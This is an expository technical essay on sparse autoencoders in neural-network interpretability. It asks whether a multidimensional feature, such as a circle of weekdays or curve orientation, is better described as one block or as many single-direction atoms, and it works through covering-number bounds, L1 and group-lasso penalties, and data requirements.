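# One multidimensional block or many one-dimensional atoms: when two sparse descriptions of the same activations can be told apart

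## What does it mean to describe the same activations by one block or by many atoms?

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers, called the *activation*, for each position of the input (a word fragment in a text, a patch in an image). The value of d is 768 in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and 4,096 in the larger Mistral-7B. A single entry rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, so researchers who want to know how a network works often start by rewriting each activation as a sum of more meaningful parts, called *features*.

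The same activations can have more than one sparse description. Some features, such as a compass bearing or a colour, seem to need several numbers. A researcher can describe such a feature as one part with several adjustable numbers, called a *block*, or as a large collection of single directions, called *atoms*, of which about one is in use at a time. Both descriptions can rebuild the same activations, the atoms to any desired accuracy, and both use about one part per input, so it is not obvious what evidence would favour one over the other.

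### Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

A *dictionary* is the full set of unit-length directions, called *atoms*, available for rebuilding activations. A *code* for an activation gives the amount of each atom to add, and it is *sparse* if nearly all of those amounts are zero. Sparsity matters because dictionaries usually hold many more than d atoms, and then infinitely many codes give the same sum. The superposition hypothesis is the reason for using so many atoms. It holds that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, with some overlap between their directions, because only a few features are present in any one input.

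A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns the dictionary and the codes together. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. Each unit of the code, or *latent*, has an atom aᵢ, and the SAE runs in two steps:

- Encoding: fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·(x − c) + βᵢ). The latent compares the activation x with a learned direction wᵢ, adds a learned offset βᵢ, and outputs zero if the result is negative.
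- Decoding: x̂ = c + f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …, where c is a constant vector shared by all inputs.

Training lowers the squared error between x and x̂ while a penalty or constraint keeps most of the fᵢ at zero. The L1 version, which Bricken and colleagues used, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the fᵢ, so latents that fire more strongly are penalized more. The atoms have length one, so training cannot reduce the penalty by making the atoms longer and the fᵢ smaller. The L0 version adds the same penalty for each active latent, whatever its value. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) writes the objective with this count, but notes that in practice a smoother penalty replaces it, because a count gives no useful gradient. TopK has no penalty. It keeps the s largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number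 of active latents directly.

Because the encoder never outputs a negative fᵢ, each atom covers a ray rather than a whole line, and the opposite direction needs its own atom. We call these atoms *one-sided*.

### Blocks, and two meanings of dimension

A block is a group of b directions that the code selects together. If the dictionary has G blocks, the code for an activation consists of G vectors z₁, …, z_G with b coordinates each. The columns of the matrix D_g are the directions of block g, and the reconstruction is the sum of D_g z_g over the active blocks, those with non-zero z_g. *Block sparsity* is the number of active blocks. Each active block adds one to this count, and its coordinates can have any size and either sign.

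The TopK rule extends directly to blocks. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) both rank blocks by the length of their coordinate vectors and keep the top s. Length is the natural quantity because a block defines a subspace with no preferred basis. If we rotate the directions inside the block and rotate the coordinates to match, the sum D_g z_g and the length of z_g stay the same.

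Fel and colleagues also give a probabilistic reason for leaving the coordinates free. Suppose each block is present independently with some fixed probability, and that when it is present, its coordinates are uniformly distributed in a ball of given radius. If the dictionary is known and the noise is Gaussian, the most probable code minimises squared error plus a constant times the number of active blocks. This is a good argument for block sparsity on data made of blocks, but it assumes the blocks exist, so it is not evidence that a network's activations are made of them.

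The right value of b depends on the dimension of the subspace a feature spans, which can be larger than the dimension of the feature itself. The *feature manifold* is the set of values a feature takes, and its dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. The *feature subspace* is the smallest linear subspace that contains all those values. For example, a circle has dimension one because an angle specifies each point, but it spans a two-dimensional plane.

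The gap can be much wider than that. Fel and colleagues trained a 16-dimensional block on InceptionV1, an image classifier that represents the orientation of curves. Orientation is a single angle, but as they turned a curve through a full circle, the block's output went round once in one plane, twice in another and three times in a third. Those planes held 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance. So a one-dimensional manifold took up at least six dimensions of activation space. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah warns against keeping only the largest plane and treating the others as noise, because the smaller components may give the network the distances it needs between neighbouring values.

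### One circle, written three ways

The simplest case that shows the ambiguity is a unit circle. Take two perpendicular directions u and v of length one in the activation space, and let the feature's value at angle θ be

x(θ) = cos θ · u + sin θ · v.

We assume for now that the activation contains nothing else. Circles of roughly this kind do occur in language models. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B.

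The one-block description uses a single block with directions u and v and coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). The block is active at every angle and reconstructs the activations exactly.

**Four basis atoms.** With one-sided atoms, u and v alone cannot reach the parts of the circle where the cosine or the sine is negative. Adding −u and −v repairs this. At 30 degrees the code is 0.87 of u and 0.5 of v; at 150 degrees it is 0.87 of −u and 0.5 of v. Two atoms are active everywhere except at the four angles where the point lies exactly on an atom, and the reconstruction is again exact. (Three atoms at 120 degrees to each other would also do.)

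With N one-sided atoms at equal angles around the unit circle, the point at angle θ can be approximated using only the nearest atom. If the angle between the point and that atom is δ, the best amount of the atom is cos δ and the remaining error is sin δ. The error is largest halfway between two atoms, where it is sin(π/N). With 12 atoms, this is about a quarter of the radius.

| Description | Active units | Active numbers | Directions in the dictionary | Largest error |
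|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block, b = 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Four one-sided basis atoms | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| N one-sided atoms around the circle | about 1 | about 1 | N | sin(π/N) |

The block and the N atoms use the same number of active units, but the block encodes the angle in its coordinates, while the N atoms encode it in which atom is active. If the feature also varies in strength, so that the circle becomes a disc, the active atom's value encodes the strength and its identity still encodes the angle. A count of active units does not include the block's second coordinate or the number of atoms from which the active one is chosen.

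The word "about" in the table reflects a practical problem. TopK with s = 1 compares the latents with each other and keeps exactly one. The plain encoder instead compares each latent's input with that latent's own threshold, so a strong activation some way from the latent's direction can pass a threshold that a weak activation closer to it does not. A commenter on the LessWrong post *do sparse autoencoders find true features* raised this doubt about SAEs with a single hidden layer, arguing that several neighbouring latents will fire together unless all inputs have the same magnitude.

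In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) name the ways ordinary atoms can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of atoms spans the feature subspace, and all of them are active on every value. In *tiling*, different atoms cover different regions, as the N atoms do here. They call tiling *shattering* when the sets of active atoms for different regions hardly overlap, and *dilution* when the sets overlap substantially but no small group accounts for the feature. They mostly found dilution when they trained SAEs on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, so real codes are messier than any row of the table.

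The four basis atoms nearly capture the circle but don't meet the definition, because the active pair changes from quadrant to quadrant. Two one-sided atoms can strictly capture it if the constant vector c is −u − v and the two latents output 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative. But c is still present when an input lacks the feature, so both latents have to stay at 1 to cancel it. In a dictionary with thousands of features, a great many latents would be permanently on, and the code would no longer be sparse.

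All of these codes are possible in principle, but training may not find any of them, including the block codes. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) notes that a concept may not end up in a single block even when the autoencoder has room for it there, and *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) documents synthetic features that split across two blocks.

### Where the question came from

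An early form of the puzzle concerned a network's own neurons rather than the atoms of a dictionary. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Olah and Josh Batson asked how a vision network might represent the orientation of a curve. It could use one neuron whose output is the angle, or two neurons for the sine and the cosine. Earlier work had found about ten neurons in InceptionV1, each responding to a limited range of orientations. This is the circle example again, except that the network itself, rather than a dictionary trained on it, seems to have done the tiling.

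Fel and colleagues later recovered the same curves in a single block, and they regard the many separate SAE latents for orientation as an artifact of the SAE. They may be right, but this is less clear than it sounds, because the network's own neurons are also selective for orientation, and a 16-dimensional block has room for ten separate neurons as well as one smooth curve.

Bricken and colleagues raised this question about dictionaries. They found that larger SAEs replace a latent with several finer ones, a pattern they called *feature splitting*. One latent for text in base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) in a dictionary of 512 atoms became three with 4,096 atoms and many more with 16,384. They suggested that features need not be one-dimensional and might form manifolds. They added that some manifolds would have no unique description by a finite number of one-dimensional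 features, and that this might be why the splitting continued. This was speculation, which their experiments did not test.

Engels and colleagues suggested why an SAE might use many atoms to describe a two-dimensional feature. If only two atoms span the feature, both must be active to reconstruct it, unless the feature is a mixture of parts that never occur together. A sparsity penalty penalizes both activations, so the SAE is likely to learn many atoms spread over the plane instead. (Because activations can't be negative, a circle centred on the origin needs four atoms with two active at a time, but the argument is the same.) They made this argument in passing, to justify searching for multidimensional features among clusters of similar atoms, and it omits reconstruction error. Spreading many atoms over the plane saves one active latent but increases that error, so whether it lowers the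 total loss depends on how heavily the loss weights each and on how many atoms are available.

Olah's 2024 note states most directly that the two descriptions are nearly equivalent. Each point on a multidimensional feature defines a ray, which behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning. The multidimensional feature is then something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged. Olah suggests continuity as a sign that it is one multidimensional feature and not a set of one-dimensional features that occur together. For example, if a network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the points between the days have meanings that a list of seven separate days would miss.

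### Two descriptions that always fit

Any test that is supposed to choose between blocks and atoms has to reject two descriptions that fit every possible dataset.

One many-atom description gives each data point its own atom. Its dictionary contains every activation divided by its length, so each input has a code with one active latent and no error. The dictionary is then a copy of the data. Testing it on new activations reveals this, but helps little in the limiting case a LessWrong commenter had in mind, where the dictionary has a latent for every possible input direction.

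The other puts the whole activation space into a single block, with b = d and G = 1. The block is always active, its coordinates are the activation itself, and the error is zero on both old and new data. This description explains nothing, but it has only one active unit, the same as for the circle's own block.

Reconstruction error cannot rule out either description, and it falls as the dictionary moves towards either one. Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction of activations from the image model DINOv3 improved steadily as they added blocks to the dictionary and as they enlarged each block. They concluded that reconstruction quality alone could not rank the alternatives.

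A penalty on dictionary size discourages using one atom per data point, and a penalty on active coefficients discourages using a block that fills the space. But these penalties also affect both descriptions of the circle. The block uses two active coefficients where the N atoms use about one, and the atoms need N directions where the block needs two. Which description scores better therefore depends on the ratio of the two penalties and on how much error one is willing to accept.

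## How many one-dimensional atoms does it take to replace a subspace?

One block reconstructs the circle exactly, while N one-sided atoms reconstruct it with a maximum error of sin(π/N). The required N depends on the error we accept and, much more strongly, on the dimension of the feature. Errors below are fractions of the feature's length, so an error of 10% is a squared error of 1%.

### The circle, exactly

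With N atoms at equal angles, the largest squared error is sin²(π/N), which occurs halfway between neighbouring atoms. No other arrangement does better, because each atom approximates the points on one arc, and N arcs all shorter than 2π/N can't cover the circle.

It takes 32 one-sided atoms to bring the largest squared error below 1%. The error is 1.02% with 31 atoms and 0.96% with 32. If coefficients could be negative, each atom could also represent the opposite point, so 16 would be enough. The average squared error is about a third of the largest.

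For large N, sin(π/N) is close to π/N, so reducing the error tenfold takes about ten times as many atoms. An error of 1% takes 315. If the feature takes every value on the circle, the error is above zero for any finite dictionary, so the two descriptions are only approximately equivalent. They become exactly equivalent in the limit as N goes to infinity.

Variation in strength does not increase the number of atoms needed. Each atom covers a whole ray, so multiplying a point's length by r multiplies the atom's coefficient by r and leaves the relative error unchanged. The 32 atoms that approximate the unit circle therefore also approximate the disc inside it.

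That only concerns the dictionary, but an SAE also has to compute which atom to use. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on single synthetic features. On a unit circle, the SAEs tiled the circle with latents, and the loss kept falling up to dozens of latents. On hollow spheres of higher dimension, it was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points' distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about 2b latents. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as a basis with one latent for each direction and one for its opposite.

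The encoder's threshold is a plausible reason. Suppose 32 latents around a circle share a threshold just under 0.5, so that every point of length 0.5 activates at least one latent. A point of length 2 then activates every latent within about 75 degrees of it, which is 13 or 14 latents instead of one. A TopK rule that keeps a single latent would avoid this problem, but they did not test one.

### From the circle to b dimensions

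In more than two dimensions, the atoms have to cover a sphere instead of a circle. Each atom covers a patch of values, which Bhalla and colleagues compare to a neuron's receptive field, and the number of patches grows quickly with the dimension. The number of atoms needed also depends on how many can be active together, since two atoms together cover a plane and not just two lines.

Dalili and Mahdavi combine both in one definition. For a feature whose values have length t and span a b-dimensional subspace, the *k-sparse covering number* is the smallest N such that, for some set of N unit vectors, every value of the feature lies within distance ε of the span of at most k of them. The maximum number of atoms active together is k, and the tiled circle is the case k = 1. Spans allow negative coefficients, so the definition counts signed atoms, and an SAE with one-sided atoms needs at least as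 many.

Their lower bound rests on an assumption they call *local richness*. Somewhere on the sphere of radius t inside the feature subspace, the feature's values must fill a patch: there is a direction u₀ and an angle ρ such that every direction of the subspace within ρ of u₀ occurs. Theorem 1 then states that for every k smaller than b and every ε below t sin ρ,

N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((b−k)/k),

where the constant C depends on b, k and ρ but not on ε.

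The proof is a counting argument. N atoms give at most kN^k non-empty sets of size k or less, and each set spans a subspace of at most k dimensions. (Atoms that point partly out of the feature subspace don't help, because projecting a span onto that subspace can only bring it closer to the feature's values.) The directions in which one span approximates the feature's values to within ε form a tube around the span. The tube is only about ε/t thick in each of the b−k dimensions that the span misses, so its area is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(b−k). Together the tubes must cover the patch, whose area is fixed, so N^k must grow at least like (t/ε)^(b−k), and N at least like (t/ε)^((b−k)/k).

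The theorem leaves C unspecified, but for a feature that fills its whole sphere we can do the same count with exact areas. The last column below gives the result for an error of 10%.

| Dimension b | Atoms active together, k | Exponent (b−k)/k | Growth of the bound when the error falls tenfold | Signed atoms for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 times | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | none | none | 2, with zero error |
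| 3 | 1 | 2 | 100 times | at least 200 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 3.2 times | at least 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 100,000 times | at least 290,000 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 100 times | at least 142 |

For k = 1, an SAE needs twice these numbers because its atoms are one-sided. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Dalili and Mahdavi trained had at most 49,152 atoms for everything in the layer. An SAE of that size can easily tile a plane, but it is too small to tile even one full six-dimensional feature to 10% with single atoms. If it reconstructs such a feature well, it uses several atoms at once.

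Earlier work contains similar arguments. Temlyakov's *An inequality for the entropy numbers and its application* (2013) discusses the "nonlinear Kolmogorov width" from approximation theory, which measures how well the best collection of N subspaces of dimension m approximates a set, and which gives lower bounds for approximation with m terms. Jeong and Kim (2009) prove a bound with the same exponent in *Sparse Linear Representation* and credit it essentially to Fletcher and colleagues. Their bound is on the average error over a ball, in the limit of high dimension, so the growth does not arise only in the worst case.

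Jeong and Kim also show that the bound is tight when the dictionary is exponentially large in the dimension. Their construction picks the best single atom, then repeatedly applies the same dictionary to whatever remains, and each step reduces the error by the same factor. For a feature of fixed dimension, this procedure uses on the order of (t/ε)^((b−1)/k) atoms. The two bounds agree when k = 1, while for b = 6 and k = 2 they place the true exponent between 2 and 2.5.

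Evidence from a language model is weaker. Dalili and Mahdavi took 726 SAE reconstructions of time-related content in GPT-2, which needed ten dimensions to capture 90% of their variance, and approximated each with one scaled atom from a pool of N time-related atoms. The largest error fell slowly as N grew, as the theorem predicts, since with b = 10 and k = 1 halving the error takes about 512 times as many atoms. But they fitted the height of the reference curve to the data, and the atoms came from a trained SAE rather than an optimal covering, so the error would also fall slowly if the atoms were badly placed.

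### What changes when k reaches b

Once b atoms can be active together, the number of atoms needed stops growing. Any b perpendicular directions in the feature subspace reconstruct every value exactly, and fewer than b cannot. One-sided atoms need b + 1 directions, or 2b if they come in opposite pairs, and in both cases at most b are active at a time.

Dalili and Mahdavi call this a phase transition, which is right as ε goes to zero, but the change is more gradual at ordinary levels of error. For a six-dimensional feature and an error of 10%, the area count gives lower bounds of about 290,000, 142, 17, 8 and 6 atoms as k goes from 1 to 5. Most of the drop comes from allowing a second and a third atom. At k = 6 the number stays at six however small the error, while at k = 5 the bound keeps growing, by a factor of 1.6 for each tenfold reduction in error.

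They also looked for the transition in trained SAEs. Each synthetic activation was a sum of four features, drawn from 256 with known subspaces of up to 16 dimensions, and a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents learned to reconstruct it. With 64 active latents per input, the 16-dimensional features occupied an average of 32 atoms each, as expected from one opposite pair along each of 16 directions. Reducing the active latents to 32 raised that average to 647, while the 12-dimensional features stayed near 23. The SAE then explained only 47% of the variance inside the 16-dimensional subspaces, down from 93%, so the 647 atoms were a scattered, poor approximation that could not replace the block.

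### Noise and other features

Theorem 1 covers a single feature, but real activations contain many. Proposition 1 of Dalili and Mahdavi extends the bound to sums of up to s features plus noise. Let μ be the largest cosine between a direction in one feature's subspace and a direction in another's. Suppose μ(2s−1) < 1, the noise has length at most η, no other feature is longer than t, and every value in the single-feature case still occurs in some allowed input. Then the bound holds with ε replaced by ε + η + μst, as long as this sum is less than t sin ρ.

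With this replacement, the bound no longer grows without limit as ε shrinks if the amount of interference is fixed. For example, if 20 active features have a cosine of 0.02 between them, the condition holds (0.02 × 39 = 0.78), but μst is already 0.4t. For b = 6 and k = 1, the factor that multiplies C is then below 100 however accurate the reconstruction is, compared with 100,000 for the isolated feature at an error of 10%.

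A second restriction is that k, the total number of atoms active across all features, must be smaller than the dimension of the one feature under study. The SAEs in the paper's own comparisons keep between 30 and 285 latents active per input, so features of a few dimensions fall well outside the proposition. The proposition also doesn't prevent an SAE from using b atoms on one feature and fewer on the others. I would treat the covering bound as a good account of what single atoms can do for an isolated feature, but as a much weaker guide to what an SAE has to do when all features share a budget of active atoms.

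### Features that leave most of their subspace empty

Local richness excludes two kinds of feature that may be common. The first is a feature with finitely many values. If the days of the week are seven fixed directions in a plane, seven atoms with one active at a time reconstruct them with zero error, at any strength. A finite dictionary then matches the block exactly, so reconstruction error can't distinguish the two descriptions, even though the block uses two directions and the dictionary uses seven.

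Whether a feature is of this kind depends on the activations the network produces. If context shifts "Tuesday" a little towards Wednesday, the seven points become seven clouds, and the seven atoms leave an error that depends on the width of the clouds. In principle, one can look for the difference by lowering ε and tracking N, which stops at seven for seven fixed values but keeps rising in proportion to 1/ε for a continuous circle.

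This works only when the allowed error is smaller than the spacing between values. Neighbouring weekdays on an even circle are 51 degrees apart, so an atom halfway between two of them represents each with an error of 43%. Below that tolerance, each weekday needs its own atom. The 366 days of a year would be about one degree apart. At an allowed error of 10%, they would need 31 atoms, compared with 32 for the continuous circle, and each day would need its own atom only when the allowed error is below about 0.9%.

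The other exception is a thin curve in three or more dimensions, which contains no patch of the sphere. For example, Fel and colleagues found that the representation of curve orientation in InceptionV1 goes round once, twice and three times in three different planes. If those planes held all the variation and the motion in each were a perfect circle, the path would be about 10.3 long on the unit sphere in six dimensions. Spacing 52 one-sided atoms evenly along it would bring the error below 10%. Filling the whole sphere would take more than half a million atoms.

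With one active atom, the number of atoms needed depends on how many dimensions the feature's directions *vary* in, while the size of a block depends on how many dimensions they *span*. For a feature like curve orientation, tiling takes fairly few atoms, but the block has to be large.

### Does tiling need more data?

More atoms might also require more training data, which is slow to produce because every activation requires running the language model. On Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found that producing the activations took about 25 times as long as their block autoencoder's training passes on them. They then compare two sample sizes for a single feature, without noise.

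For the tiling, Proposition 4 fixes a dictionary of N atoms and assigns each sample to its nearest atom. For every atom to receive at least one sample with probability 1−δ, the number of samples n must be at least (N−1) log(N(1−δ)/δ). This is the coupon collector's problem, where it takes many samples to reach the last few atoms. For the subspace, Theorem 4 assumes samples spread uniformly over the full sphere and estimates the subspace from the top b eigenvectors of their second-moment matrix. With probability 1−δ, every value lies within ε of the estimated subspace if n ≥ 128 b² log(2d/δ) t²/ε².

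In powers of t/ε, the subspace needs 2 and the tiling at least b−1, so for small errors in more than three dimensions the tiling needs far more data. The constants change the picture at moderate errors. For d = 768, an error of 10% and 95% confidence, the formulas give:

| Dimension b | Samples necessary to reach every atom | Samples sufficient for the subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86 | 530,000 |
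| 6 | 4.6 million | 4.8 million |

The two figures are level in six dimensions, and for the circle the tiling's figure looks thousands of times smaller. At an error of 1% in six dimensions, the tiling's figure is much larger, about 800 billion against 480 million.

These numbers are a poor guide to the real requirements, because one column is a minimum and the other is only a guarantee. Without noise, any b samples in general position span the subspace, so two samples are enough for the circle and six for the six-dimensional feature. Proposition 4 requires one sample per atom, but it assumes the atoms are already in place and doesn't cover learning them. An autoencoder trained on real activations never receives the feature alone, so it must also learn which inputs contain it. Neither result covers that step, for blocks or for atoms.

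## Which description does a sparsity penalty prefer?

An L1 penalty depends on the size of the latents' outputs but not on the number of atoms in the dictionary. An extra atom therefore adds nothing to the penalty on inputs that don't use it, and if a finer tiling lowers the sum of the outputs even slightly, the lowest possible loss goes down. Engels and colleagues' argument that SAEs will tile a plane left out the reconstruction error that arises when only one atom is active. If reconstruction must be exact, there is no such error, because two neighbouring atoms combine to reconstruct any point between them, and only the L1 penalties need to be compared.

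### The cost of a circle

Place N one-sided atoms at equal angles around the unit circle, with N at least 3, and take a point x on the circle between the neighbours a₁ and a₂. Let φ be the angle between x and the direction halfway between the two atoms, so φ runs from −π/N to π/N. Solving x = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ gives

f₁ = sin(π/N − φ) / sin(2π/N) and f₂ = sin(π/N + φ) / sin(2π/N),

and the two outputs add up to cos φ / cos(π/N).

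No other code is cheaper. If m is the unit vector halfway between the two atoms, then m·a is at most cos(π/N) for every atom a in the dictionary. Since m·x is the sum of the terms fᵢ(m·aᵢ), it is at most cos(π/N) times the sum of the outputs, and m·x equals cos φ. The mean of cos φ over the arc is sin(π/N)/(π/N), so the mean L1 cost is

tan(π/N) / (π/N).

Straight lines between neighbouring atoms form a regular polygon inside the circle. Every point on the polygon's boundary is a weighted average of two atoms and has a penalty of exactly 1. A point on the circle between two atoms lies slightly outside the polygon, and its penalty is the factor by which one has to enlarge the polygon to reach it. This factor is called the *gauge* of the polygon. Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues (2010), in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems*, use the gauge to turn any set of atoms into a penalty,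 the smallest sum of non-negative coefficients with which the atoms reproduce a vector. If the set contains the opposite of each atom, the gauge is a norm, the *atomic norm*. As N grows, the polygon approaches the circle and the penalty of every point on the circle approaches 1.

| Atoms N | Mean L1 cost | Largest L1 cost | Mean loss at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 1.414 | 0.1175 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 1.082 | 0.0997 |
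| 12 | 1.023 | 1.035 | 0.0970 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 1.009 | 0.0955 |
| limit | 1 | 1 | 0.0950 |

The last column gives the loss when reconstruction need not be exact. This loss is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the outputs, using the best code for each point x. In the limit, an atom lies exactly at x. Its best output is 1 − λ, which leaves an error of λ and a loss of λ − λ²/2.

Tiling gives a lower penalty at every N, but adding atoms soon makes little difference, because the penalty exceeds 1 by about 3.3/N². Going from the four basis atoms to eight removes 80% of the avoidable penalty, and adding atoms beyond 24 can reduce it by only another 0.6%. This fits the experiments of Michaud and colleagues, who describe the reduction in total loss from tiling a circle as slight.

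With exact reconstruction, the codes behind these numbers use two latents for every point that isn't on an atom, however many atoms there are. If some error is allowed, the best code for a point of length 1 at angle δ from the nearest atom uses a single atom only if sin δ is at most λ tan(π/N). At λ = 0.1, this holds for about 10% of the circle. On the other 90%, the best code still uses two neighbouring atoms.

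A closely related problem in signal processing is finding which frequencies are present in a signal, with waves as the atoms. *Harnessing Sparsity over the Continuum* (2019) explains that when L1 is run on a fixed grid of frequencies, the true frequency almost never falls on the grid, however fine it is, and the recovered code may contain many spurious components. So as a tiling gets finer, its L1 penalty approaches that of a single active atom, but the code may still use many atoms.

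An L1 penalty favors tiling more strongly as the feature's dimension grows. For a feature spread evenly over a sphere in b dimensions, a basis with both signs gives coefficients with a mean L1 norm of about √(2b/π), which is 1.5 in three dimensions and 2.04 in six. The lowest possible L1 norm is still 1. The largest for any dictionary is 1/cos δ, where δ is now the largest angle between any direction and its nearest atom. Keeping the L1 norm near its minimum takes far fewer atoms than keeping the single-atom error, sin δ, small. In six dimensions, a single-atom error of 10% takes at least 290,000 signed atoms, while the same area count gives a lower bound of only 220 for an L1 norm within 10% of the minimum. An SAE of ordinary width could therefore achieve most of the possible L1 reduction on a six-dimensional feature, provided it uses several atoms at once.

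### Why a block costs the same as an infinitely fine tiling

Suppose the dictionary contains *every* unit vector in a block's subspace. Suppose also that the block's directions, the columns of D, are perpendicular unit vectors, and let v = Dz.

- The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. Since the atoms have length one, the outputs of any code for v add up to at least ‖v‖.
- One atom reaches this minimum: the atom v/‖v‖, with output ‖v‖.
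- Because the columns of D are perpendicular and of length one, ‖v‖ equals ‖z‖.

The smallest L1 penalty over all unit vectors of the block is therefore √(z₁² + … + z_b²), the Euclidean norm of the block's coordinates. With several blocks, the same argument applies to each block's share of the reconstruction, so the total is ‖z₁‖ + … + ‖z_G‖.

This sum is the *group lasso* penalty. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, studied it for regressions in which several variables encode one factor and should enter or leave the model together. They credit the idea to Bakin. They wanted a method whose result, unlike that of the ordinary L1 penalty, does not depend on the basis chosen for each factor. Rao, Recht and Nowak (2011), in *Tight Measurement Bounds for Exact Recovery of Structured Sparse Signals*, prove the identity for groups of coordinates,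 including groups that overlap. They assume that the groups are known in advance, so their recovery guarantees do not show whether the groups exist.

The identity also holds when reconstruction is inexact. Any given reconstruction has the same penalty in both descriptions, so the minimum of error plus penalty is the same for every activation and every λ. For a single feature, the best block code shortens the coordinate vector by λ and keeps its direction. Fel and colleagues build this operation, the block soft-threshold, into one of their block autoencoders. In the infinite tiling, the same atom stays active and its output drops by λ, which gives the same reconstruction. A group penalty therefore cannot distinguish a block from an infinitely fine tiling of it, however much data there is.

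Any real tiling is finite, so its penalty is slightly larger, by a factor of at most 1/cos(π/N) in a plane. *On Gridless Sparse Methods for Line Spectral Estimation* (2014) proves the corresponding limit for wave-shaped atoms, showing that the L1 penalty on a grid of frequencies converges to the atomic norm as the grid becomes finer. Such ties occur because a penalty of this kind depends only on the convex hull of the atoms. *The Ordered Weighted ℓ1 Norm* (2014) points out that adding atoms inside the hull leaves the norm unchanged.

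The tie requires each block to have weight 1. In their implementation, Yuan and Lin multiply each block's norm by √b, which brings the result close to a standard analysis of variance in balanced experiments. *Group Lasso with Overlaps* (2011) shows more generally that a block of weight w acts like a disc of atoms of length 1/w. With the √b weight, the penalty for a block spanning the plane is 1.414 at every point of the unit circle. The penalty for the four basis atoms averages 1.273 and never exceeds 1.414, so even they do better than the block on average. A weight below 1 would favour the block over any tiling. The choice of weight therefore settles the comparison before anyone examines the activations, and the reason for using √b comes from regression and has no obvious bearing on neural networks.

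The penalty is also lowest for two useless descriptions that fit any dataset. For an exact code, neither the L1 penalty nor the unweighted group penalty can be below ‖x‖. A dictionary with one atom per data point reaches that minimum on every input in the data, and so does a single block that fills the whole activation space. For example, if two perpendicular features of lengths 3 and 4 occur together, two separate blocks give a penalty of 7, while the block that fills the space gives 5, as does an atom that points in the direction of the activation.

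*Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (Bach, Mairal and Ponce, 2008) proves that, under an L1 penalty, if the dictionary can grow without limit, an optimal dictionary is a copy of the data with one active atom per input. *C²R* (2026) gives a related lemma for SAEs: at equal reconstruction quality, the L1 penalty is lower for splitting and *absorption*, in which a general latent stays off because a more specific latent already includes its direction, than for two separate perpendicular latents. Equal quality is hard to achieve here, because an atom aimed at the combination of 3 and 4 reconstructs only inputs in which the two features have that ratio.

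Both papers therefore make the penalty depend on more than one input at a time. Bach and colleagues collect each atom's outputs over the whole dataset and penalize a mixture of the L1 and Euclidean norms of that list. For n points spread evenly around the circle, the Euclidean part alone is √(2n) for two signed basis atoms and about √(nN) for N tiled atoms, so a tiling with 32 atoms has four times the penalty of the basis. This penalty separates the descriptions because it favors using the same atom on many inputs. But it would also replace seven fixed weekday directions in a plane with two basis atoms, even though the seven-atom description may well be better.

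### What an extra atom gains when a basis is already there

Once an SAE has learned a basis for a feature, it can reconstruct the feature exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi ask whether adding more atoms in the same subspace would still lower an L1 objective. They take a single feature with values spread uniformly over a sphere of radius t in b dimensions, allow outputs of either sign, and give every input the code that minimizes the loss. The loss is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute outputs. Their argument has four steps.

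1. **Shrinkage.** The basis directions are perpendicular, so the best output for each can be found separately. It is the input's coordinate moved towards zero by λ, or zero if the coordinate is smaller than λ.
2. **Residual.** If every coordinate is larger than λ, the code misses exactly λ in each of them. On the unit circle at 30 degrees with λ = 0.1, the coordinates 0.87 and 0.5 become 0.77 and 0.4. The residual is (0.1, 0.1), which points along the diagonal whatever the exact angle in that quadrant.
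3. **Test.** Add a unit atom with coordinates c₁, …, c_b in the basis, and write ‖c‖₁ for the sum of their absolute values. Turning this atom on by a small amount reduces the error term at a rate equal to its dot product with the residual, and costs λ. If the signs of the input match the signs of c, the dot product is λ‖c‖₁. This is more than λ unless the new atom is a basis direction or its opposite.
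4. **Gain.** With the basis outputs held fixed, the best output for the new atom is λ(‖c‖₁ − 1), and it lowers the loss on that input by (λ²/2)(‖c‖₁ − 1)².

Step 3 is Theorem 2. It requires λ to be below t/√b, since otherwise no input has all its coordinates above λ. Proposition 2 multiplies the gain by the probability p that an input has all coordinates above λ and the right signs:

R(basis) − R(basis plus new atom) ≥ (λ²/2)(‖c‖₁ − 1)² · p,

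where R is the mean loss under the best codes. The right-hand side is positive for *any* new direction in the subspace.

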